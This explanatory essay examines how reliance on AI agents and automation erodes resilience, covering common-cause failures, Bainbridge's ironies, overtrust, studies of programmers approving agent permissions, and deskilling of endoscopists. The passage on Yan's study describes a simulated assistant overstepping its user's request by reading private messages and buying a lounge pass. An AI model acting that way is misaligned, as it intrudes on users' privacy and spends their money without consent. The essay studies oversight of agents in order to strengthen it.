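# How reliance on automated agents can make systems fragile

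## What resilience means and how automation can lower it

An artificial agent is software that makes decisions or takes actions with little or no human approval of each step. Examples include a trading algorithm and an AI model that uses other software to book freight or process claims. People and institutions rely on an agent when they use its output or action in place of their own. They mostly have good reasons to do so, since the work is faster, costs less and often contains fewer mistakes. But when the agent stops or goes wrong, the staff who used to do the job may already have left, the old equipment may have been scrapped, and the organisations that could have helped may have lost the same agent at the same time.

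Reliance becomes dependence when nobody can end it quickly without losing the service. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a framework for regulated firms, grades AI components by what the firm could use instead. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider within acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could fall back to a reduced path, such as a manual process or a set of fixed rules. It is irreducible if nothing can take over. If a bank replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with a learned model and then switches off the old rules, the monitoring goes from degradable to irreducible, however well the new model works. This dependence may cause no harm for a year or more, but it is one of the "background conditions for future failures" described in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), which looks at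 what AI companies can do to limit the harm from agents.

### Resilience, reliability and trustworthiness

Resilience is a system's ability to keep its essential functions going through a disturbance, recover, and adapt afterwards. It differs from reliability, which is only how rarely the system fails. Good tyres make a car more reliable, but continuing a journey after a puncture takes a spare wheel and a driver who knows how to fit it. One quality can rise while the other falls, since a driver who has gone fifteen years without a puncture may well have forgotten how to change a wheel.

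Trustworthiness also differs from resilience. Most rules and standards for AI concern whether a system is accurate, fair, documented and properly overseen. Shelby points out that a firm can satisfy all of them and still depend on one outside provider for an important service, with no rehearsed way to continue without it. Rules about trustworthiness apply to the model and count harm, bias or opacity as failure, while rules about resilience apply to the service and assume that any component will eventually fail.

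Disaster engineering supplies a way to put a number on this. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed it in 2003, in a paper on how communities withstand earthquakes. Let Q(t) be the quality of a service at time t, as a percentage of normal. If the shock comes at time t₀ and full service returns at t₁, then

resilience loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

On a graph of service over time, the loss of service is the area between full service and actual service. If an agent fails and the service runs at 40% of normal for three hours, the loss is 60 percentage points for three hours, or 180 percent-hours. A fallback is the people, skills, equipment or second supplier that take over when the agent fails. If the same service can fall back on manual work that keeps it at 80% of normal, the loss is 20 points for three hours, or 60 percent-hours.

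The fallback's condition matters as much as its existence. If the staff need an hour to start, the service runs at 40% for one hour and 80% for two, and the loss is 100. If they are also out of practice and only reach 60%, the loss is 140. The agent fails equally often in all these cases, so its reliability record would be the same.

The measure treats every lost unit of service as equal, so it suits an ambulance line poorly. It also depends on someone measuring the right thing. A count of answers, for example, would show no loss during silent degradation, when a system keeps answering on time but its answers get worse.

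### Why averages mislead

Losses in percent-hours can be added across services, but the total doesn't show whether they happen at the same time. Suppose ten services are each without their AI model 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Expected downtime is roughly 876 service-hours a year whether they use ten different models that fail independently or all share one, but if they share one, all ten lose it at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI failures might spread, gives the general rule that expected losses add up whether or not the failures are independent, while dependence changes the chance of severe losses happening at the same time.

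With independent models, three or more services are down together for about one hour a year, and the probability that all ten are down at once is 1 in 10²⁰. With the shared model, all ten are down together for the full 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time.

The shared model is better for a customer who needs all ten services at once, because all ten work 99% of the time, compared with only about 90% for independent models. Concentration is bad for a society in which the services can stand in for each other. A hospital that loses its scheduling agent can send patients to its neighbours, unless they have lost theirs too. The equal averages therefore make the shared model look better than it is, because they leave out the extra harm an outage does when the substitutes are also down. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly caution that interactions between systems can change the size of each loss, so an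 analyst cannot simply carry over figures from isolated scenarios.

Systemic fragility means that one fault or shock causes losses across many organisations or a whole service. Ten organisations that use the same model have this fragility, even if each has bought an excellent product.

### What shared causes do to backups

The obvious remedy is to add a second copy, but its benefit depends on the two copies failing independently. If each fails with probability 0.01 and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. A common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once because they share a cause, can undo the benefit of having a spare, as Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Nuclear engineers led the work on this problem, and their first guideline dates from 1975. By the early 1990s, most new safety studies of nuclear plants found that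 such failures contributed significantly to the estimated frequency of core damage, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992).

The simplest model of the problem, and the most common according to Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, has one extra parameter, usually written as beta and here as b. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other copies. If a component fails with probability p, it fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − b)p, and the shared cause strikes with probability bp. Two copies are both lost if each fails for its own reasons or if the shared cause strikes, so

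probability that both fail ≈ ((1 − b)p)² + bp.

With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is 0.00108, about eleven times the independent value, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the shared cause. A third copy lowers the total only to 0.0010007, compared with one in a million if failures were independent, because adding copies cannot bring it below bp.

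Rausand reports that the checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values of b between 0.5% and 5% for the computing part of safety equipment, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. The IAEA guidance suggests 10% as a presumably conservative value for a first screening. When b is 0.5%, a pair of copies is about one and a half times as likely to fail together as it would be if the failures were independent, so the problem is sometimes small.

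It is harder to estimate b for software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model for duplicate software in digital control systems, partly because there was a lack of operating data from which to estimate its parameters. There is presumably even less data for AI agents. But b can be estimated without data for two subscriptions to the same model at the same provider. They share nearly every cause of an outage, so b is close to 1. At b = 1 the formula returns p, which means the second subscription adds no protection against an outage.

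The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every copy or none, never two out of three. It also holds p fixed when b changes, so removing a shared cause makes independent failures more frequent in the model, and Rausand says practitioners often forget to correct for this. The model's more lasting lesson is where to look for shared causes, which according to Rausand means looking for similarities: the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. Engineers usually treat fully diverse components as safe from common causes, but the IAEA guidance warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. That warning would apply well to two AI products from competing vendors that both run on one company's model, and to a human reviewer whose only view of the situation is the agent's own summary.

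### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

For most automated systems, the last backup is a person. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation does to that person, and it covers mainly process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. The designer automates the tasks that are easy to specify and leaves the operator with those the designer could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

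Operators need skill to take over a process from automation. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like a novice. They cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy handling. They also have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

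Operators can also lose their knowledge of a process when automation runs it, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Even a skilled operator needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge observes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have to take over in an emergency don't have that time.

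Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm breaks. Having the operator keep a log does not ensure attention either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the owner installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, until the fault is too large to correct. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

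She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. She acknowledged that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has anticipated, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. This led to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

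*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates people who lose ability when AI does their work and regain it when they have to work alone. With a highly capable AI that was always available, human ability settled at 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, ability settled at 0.346. Across the settings tested, the improvement ranged from 1.2-fold to 11-fold. The model's equations assume that practice builds skill, so the direction of the effect was built in, and its size isn't based on measurements of real workers. Still, the simulation suggests that there may be quite a strong tradeoff between an agent's reliability and its users' competence.

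In her paper, Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Her most testable claim is a worry she reports that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of her day with skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Her argument also assumes that a person takes over when the automation fails, so it is much weaker where a second machine takes over or the process can stop with little harm.

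### Five routes from reliance to fragility

Bainbridge wrote about one operator and one plant. When many organisations use agents that interact, relying on them can make the system fragile in five ways.

1. Lost checking: people who see an agent succeed day after day stop examining its output, often through overtrust (trusting a system more than its actual reliability in the situation warrants), and so a fault runs for longer before anyone catches it.
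2. Lost skill: people lose an ability through lack of practice after a task is automated, which is called deskilling, and newcomers may never acquire it.
3. Too little fallback capacity: the organisation still has people who can do the work, but too few of them for the load that arrives when the agent stops.
4. Shared suppliers: many organisations draw on the same model, cloud service or data source, and one fault there reaches them all.
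5. Synchronised reactions: many agents respond to the same signal in the same way at the same time, and their combined response enlarges the disturbance although no agent has malfunctioned.

Less checking, lost skills and thin fallback capacity make each failure more severe or longer for the organisation that suffers it. These weaknesses are easy to miss because the contingency plan still lists the human fallback. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". His example is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first enquiries. The firm is safe enough while its contact centre can take the full volume, but the assistant's good performance makes it tempting to shrink the centre.

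Shared suppliers and synchronised reactions can make more organisations fail together. Both problems get worse in a monoculture, where many actors use the same or very similar models and so make the same errors and react in the same way, though reactions can also synchronise without one. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional cascade in 2028 that begins with a minor bug at a large internet provider. Companies' agents respond by starting up servers at other cloud firms, whose agents read the rush of requests as a possible attack and lock out new customers. Companies with their own servers switch over to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. The story is not evidence of how likely such a cascade is, but it shows how a fallback can spread a fault when many organisations use it at the same time.

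### How automation can raise resilience

Many services never had the alert, practised people assumed in the comparisons so far. People tire, and they share causes of failure too. Rausand's list of the similarities that make components fail together includes "same procedures" and "same maintenance and operational staff". A control room in which everyone learned from the same faulty manual also has a high b.

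Some failures develop too fast for anyone to respond. Bainbridge herself holds that where a fault can develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in a pressurised-water reactor, reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Fast automatic recovery can also reduce losses. A service that goes down completely but restarts itself in ten minutes loses about 17 percent-hours, compared with 60 for the three-hour failure with a good manual fallback.

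Automation can also help people handle trouble. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but overall control in a busier cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In another study, pilots reported more planning during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think. They reported less planning when the problem was in the environment and the autopilot was dealing with it. The benefit seems to depend on how busy the person is and whether the person or the automation is handling the problem.

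The frequency of failures matters as well as their size. Suppose a manual service fails four times a year and loses 60 percent-hours each time, for a total of 240. An agent replaces it, the manual fallback deteriorates, and the new service fails once a year and loses 180 percent-hours. Each failure is three times as large, but the yearly loss is smaller. This is an improvement for a service whose users can wait. It is a change for the worse if a single loss of 180 would kill a patient or bankrupt a bank when a loss of 60 would not, or if all similar organisations fail at the same time.

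Sienicki and Sienicki, who write about catastrophe, accept that greater automation does not necessarily reduce stability, and that redundancy, diversification, effective oversight and reliable fallbacks can improve resilience. Suppose a human team and an agent each fail at a task 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. An organisation that runs the agent and keeps a team able to take over loses the service only when both fail, which happens 0.01% of the time. If it dismisses the team, it loses the service 1% of the time, the same as before it bought the agent. However, much of the saving that pays for an agent may come from dismissing the team.

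## How people stop checking a system they trust

The operator Bainbridge describes misses a fault because nobody can watch a display for long when little is happening on it. People also stop checking because they have come to believe the machine is right, even when they have time to look and the evidence is in front of them. This is hard for an observer to spot, because people behave much the same whether or not they have good reason to rely on a machine.

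### Calibrated trust, overtrust and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish trust in a machine, which is an attitude, from reliance on it, which is behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust and reliance usually go together, but an operator may trust an autopilot and have no time to switch it on, and an overworked operator may rely on a system they doubt.

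Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, both cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost some of the benefit.

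A person can judge a machine's average reliability correctly and still trust it too much on unusual jobs. Suppose an agent gets 97% of routine jobs right and 60% of unusual ones, and one job in ten is unusual. Its overall success rate is about 93%. A user who expects 93% on every job is right on average but overestimates the agent's success rate on unusual jobs by 33 points. This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between the different things the system does. That distinction matters a good deal for resilience because a disturbance brings mostly unusual jobs.

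In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would help. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how the people left in it will perform.

"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" attributes much disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation, to false alarms and to designers who overlook how rare the real event is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy readings, and one reading in a thousand is faulty. In 100,000 readings it raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so an operator who ignores every alarm is right about ten times out of eleven. An agent that asks permission before each action is like this detector,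 because nearly every request is harmless. A user who approves requests without reading them is both relying too much on the agent and ignoring its alarms.

Automation bias is a narrower idea than reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deference to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. A driver who follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign shows automation bias, while one who follows it through an unfamiliar city is only relying on it. Officials in Australia's welfare system deferred in a similar way to debts calculated by computer.

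### The evacuation experiment of 2016

In the best-known demonstration of overtrust, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. It guided half of them competently, but with the other half it first went into the wrong room and circled there. Once the participant was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The same robot stood outside the door, now lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit the participant had come in through.

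All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Robinette and colleagues tested worse robot failures on a few more participants. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most did not leave the way they had come in.

The emergency was staged, and participants may have guessed this or assumed that researchers would not let their own robot lead anyone into danger. In the main experiment, they also had no sign that the robot's exit was a bad one, so following it was not plainly a mistake. The sample was also small. If only 80% of people who had seen the robot err would follow it, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in eighteen. Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, it is unclear whether the earlier error lowered anyone's trust, only that any drop was too small to change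 what people did.

In 2015, however, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than they do. Their participants made forecasts without time pressure and could fall back on their own judgement. A person in a smoky corridor has little time and perhaps no plan, which may be why even a poor guide seemed worth following.

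### What people approve when an agent asks

Programmers now face a milder version of this choice many times a day, when they decide whether to review an AI agent's actions before approving them. Much of the usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In a study Anthropic published in early 2026, new users had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, Blockchain News reported, and the share exceeded 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

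According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and 62% had at some point switched the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped checking, because most requests are harmless. To see whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

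The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They were also working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, which may well have made them more careless than a developer at work. Anthropic published the figures in support of a product change that replaced most permission requests with a classifier that checks each action automatically. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

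Resilience depends more on how many dangerous commands both the testers and the classifier miss than on either one's score. On these numbers, a human reviewer adds almost nothing as a backup to the classifier. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so a firm that used both would still have missed 110.

Perhaps people would read more carefully if they saw only the doubtful cases. Yan (2026) tested a similar idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who work outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

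- One group decided on every action, and approved 40.3% of the seven.
- For a second group, a model screened the actions and passed on ten, including all seven that overstepped. These participants had fewer requests to read, and most of the requests were worth refusing, but they approved 46.1% of the seven.
- A third group wrote rules in advance, and could choose to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the overstepping actions that came back to them.

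Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, although the third allowed the most overreach. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the approvals, since the whole day's decisions took about two minutes. But nobody's money or privacy was at stake, and some of the extra actions were helpful. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and excluding that action lowers the first group's approval rate to 32%. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, which makes comparisons with that group slightly less reliable.

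Programmers describe their own habits in similar terms. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approve by default. Salerno and colleagues consider the first figure an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Most respondents said they check selectively, with 76.6% looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges and 63.6% at requests they did not expect.

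Selective checking works only if people can tell which cases need it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct once it passed its tests. Chatbot users took fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can write fluently and cite sources and still be wrong.

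### Overtrust or justified experience

Anthropic interpreted its early data as suggesting that people trust the agent too little and give models less freedom than they can handle, according to its text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic also notes that Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so some of the shift away from approving each action may come from users who changed the setting to suit them as they got to know the product.

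Interruptions may have risen partly because experienced users still watch the agent, but in a different way. However, people who approve each step can refuse it then and have little need to interrupt, so interruptions could rise as users switch to automatic approval, even if they pay less attention than before. Experienced users may also differ from newer ones to begin with, since people who disliked the agent probably never reached 750 sessions.

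Whether a check is worth making depends on how long it takes and what it catches. The participants in Yan's first group took about eight seconds per decision. Suppose that an agent proposes one dangerous command in every 10,000. Reading 10,000 requests at that pace takes 22 hours, and a reader who notices 13.6% of dangerous commands would spend about 163 hours for each one caught. If the worst outcome is losing a file that the developer can restore from a backup, skipping the check is sensible. If the command could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records, the check would be worth 163 hours, though a better check would take less time for each command caught. Some of the programmers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed make this distinction and relax when the agent is working in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do limited damage.

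However, experience with an agent justifies less checking only if the user keeps checking a sample of its answers. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its answers wrong, and half of those errors become obvious without checking, for example because a program crashes. To a user who never checks, 95 of every 100 answers seem correct, and each one makes the user more confident, even though 5 of the 95 are wrong. If the hidden errors doubled while the obvious ones stayed the same, the user's impression of the agent would not change.

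The planted commands are the best evidence of overtrust so far, because testers should have refused them and about 86% approved. Some of those approvals may have come from boredom rather than trust in the agent. The usage data fit either explanation.

To address this, Anthropic took most of these decisions away from people. From 14 August 2026, the classifier made them by default in new sessions on several of the company's plans. Based on the company's figures, this should make ordinary use safer. But if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The user then has to judge risky requests when the agent is already having trouble, and with less recent practice at reading them. This is the problem Bainbridge described, in a new setting. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review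 the agent's actions themselves.

### How unchecked use can spread through a group

People also see what their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) uses a mathematical model and a simulation to study what happens when seeing others skip checks makes skipping more attractive. It contains no measurements of real people.

Each simulated person faces a series of tasks and can solve each one alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify the AI's answer. Verifying takes effort, especially on harder tasks, but it is the only option that shows the person how good the answer was. Accepting an answer unchecked gives a weaker signal, which tends to make the AI look better than it is. People choose based on their current beliefs about the AI and update those beliefs after each task.

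Social proof enters as a bonus. The more of a person's contacts accepted answers unchecked on the previous round, the more attractive it becomes to do the same. To show what this feedback can do, Biswas reduces the choice to two options, skipping the check or being careful, and looks for levels of skipping that would sustain themselves:

u = σ(θ(su − c))

- u is the fraction of people who use the AI unchecked.
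- s is the strength of social proof, so su is the pull of the people who already skip.
- c is the advantage of being careful when social proof is left aside.
- θ is decisiveness, or how reliably people pick the option that looks better to them. At θ = 0 they choose at random.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the share of people who end up skipping checks depends on how many skip them at the start. If 40% do, the formula gives 35% for the next round, then 29%, then 23%, and the share settles at about 7%. If 60% do, it rises and settles at about 93%. The people and the AI are identical in both cases. A share of exactly 50% would also sustain itself, but the slightest change would send it towards 7% or 93%.

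This can happen only if θs is greater than 4. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so one extra percentage point of skippers can produce at most θs/4 extra points in the next round. If θs is below 4, any change in the share of skippers shrinks from round to round. In the example θs is 6, so a change can grow. The value of c must also lie in a certain range, which in the example is between about 0.26 and 0.34. Outside that range, the same side ends up in the majority from any starting point.

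The formula also allows hysteresis, which means that undoing a change does not undo its effect. Suppose 7% of the group's use is unchecked, and a deadline lowers c, the advantage of being careful, from 0.30 to 0.25. Unchecked use rises to about 96%. When the deadline has passed and c is back at 0.30, unchecked use falls only to 93%. To restore checking, someone would have to raise c above 0.34.

Biswas's full simulation, which used 400 people with differing abilities over 100 rounds, behaved less dramatically. To test social proof, it gave them a poor AI and hard tasks. The overreliance score is an average over all tasks, where accepting a wrong answer unchecked counts as 1, accepting a partly correct one unchecked counts as ½, and everything else counts as 0. The score was 0.30 or 0.31 without social proof, whatever the shape of the network connecting people, and about 0.51 with it. As the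 strength of social proof rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of choices in which people verified fell from 29% to 0.2%.

But the simulation showed no hysteresis or sudden tipping. Groups that began with low trust and groups that began with high trust ended in the same state, even when θ was 30. Biswas attributes this to chance, differences between people, and the advantage of being careful, which keeps changing as people learn. A gradual decline in checking may be harder to notice in practice because there is no sudden drop.

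Biswas then tried three remedies on a group in which unchecked use was visible, with s = 0.3. Regret in the table is the average loss compared with the best available choice.

| Setting | Share who verify | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use visible, no remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Verification made visible as well | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social proof weakened to 60% of its strength | 17% | 0.20 |
| Verification made cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |

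Making checks easier helped least of the remedies, because it didn't reduce the influence of seeing others skip them. The most effective remedy was making checks visible, but Biswas set the influence of seeing others check at 1.0, more than three times the influence of seeing them skip, and reports that weaker settings brought only a partial recovery. The ranking of the remedies therefore depends partly on how strong Biswas made each one.

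The model's main assumption, that people skip checks because they see others do it, is plausible but untested here. Nobody has measured s for an office of programmers. Biswas suggests measuring it by varying whether workers see their colleagues check the system's output or use it unchecked, then recording how often those workers check it themselves. If s were close to zero, unchecked use would spread for private reasons alone, and making checks easier would look like a better remedy than it does in the table.

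### How experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when the experts each named the three risks that worried them most.

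The two rankings come from different sets of people, because only experts who said they knew about a risk rated its severity, while everyone chose their top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may stand out more, or that the severity scale misses part of what worried people. The panel gave all 24 risks, including those ranked lowest for severity, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. These estimates are very high, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

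Overreliance is also hard to separate from other risks. A cyberattack does harm directly, but people who have stopped checking a system mostly let some other fault run for longer, and the experts may have counted part of that harm under the other fault. They were more definite about where overreliance would do harm. They gave health care a median rating of 4 out of 5 for vulnerability to it, since failures of medical AI can injure patients immediately.

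## Endoscopists who worked with AI and then without it

Medicine has also produced some much-debated evidence of deskilling. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on the bowel's lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the procedure. Hospitals can now buy AI software that marks possible polyps on the video as the doctor works. The software is barely an agent, because the doctor still decides what to do, but doctors can come to rely on its marks.

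The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Finding one of a patient's four adenomas therefore counts the same as finding all four. The measure is still useful, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors had its help on some days and not on others. The main analysis compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first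 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After they had started, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did.

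The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved, but the size of the fall varied a lot. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. If the women's rate had not changed, the overall rate would have been about 26.4%, so these five doctors account for roughly two thirds of the fall. The fall was also larger at the centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

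### Whether AI caused the fall

Workload is one alternative explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, and that busier doctors may be more tired or have less time. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations, or not at all.

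The suspension makes patient mix a more serious problem, because patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could have affected the result.

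On days when they used AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, also below the 28.4% they achieved before any of them had AI. A change in the patients could have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI. So could deskilling, if the doctors searched so much less carefully that the software couldn't make up for it. The drop on AI days might also be due to chance. Data from similar centres that had no AI during the same months would help to settle this, but the study had no such comparison group.

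Osmani also asked whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is closer to habit. They suggest that doctors who over-rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, and they told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less over the picture when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. The Polish data don't include how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether they hurried. In an outage, doctors might correct a careless habit within days, but they probably wouldn't recover a lost skill that quickly.

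In a letter published under the study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a more benign possibility, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can count on the software to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or to judging which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

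### Evidence from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures below are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

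| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the study could have missed a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Less experienced doctors also improve with time, which could hide a loss. Three of those in the study performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

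The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the Polish doctors may have mainly overlooked very small adenomas, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

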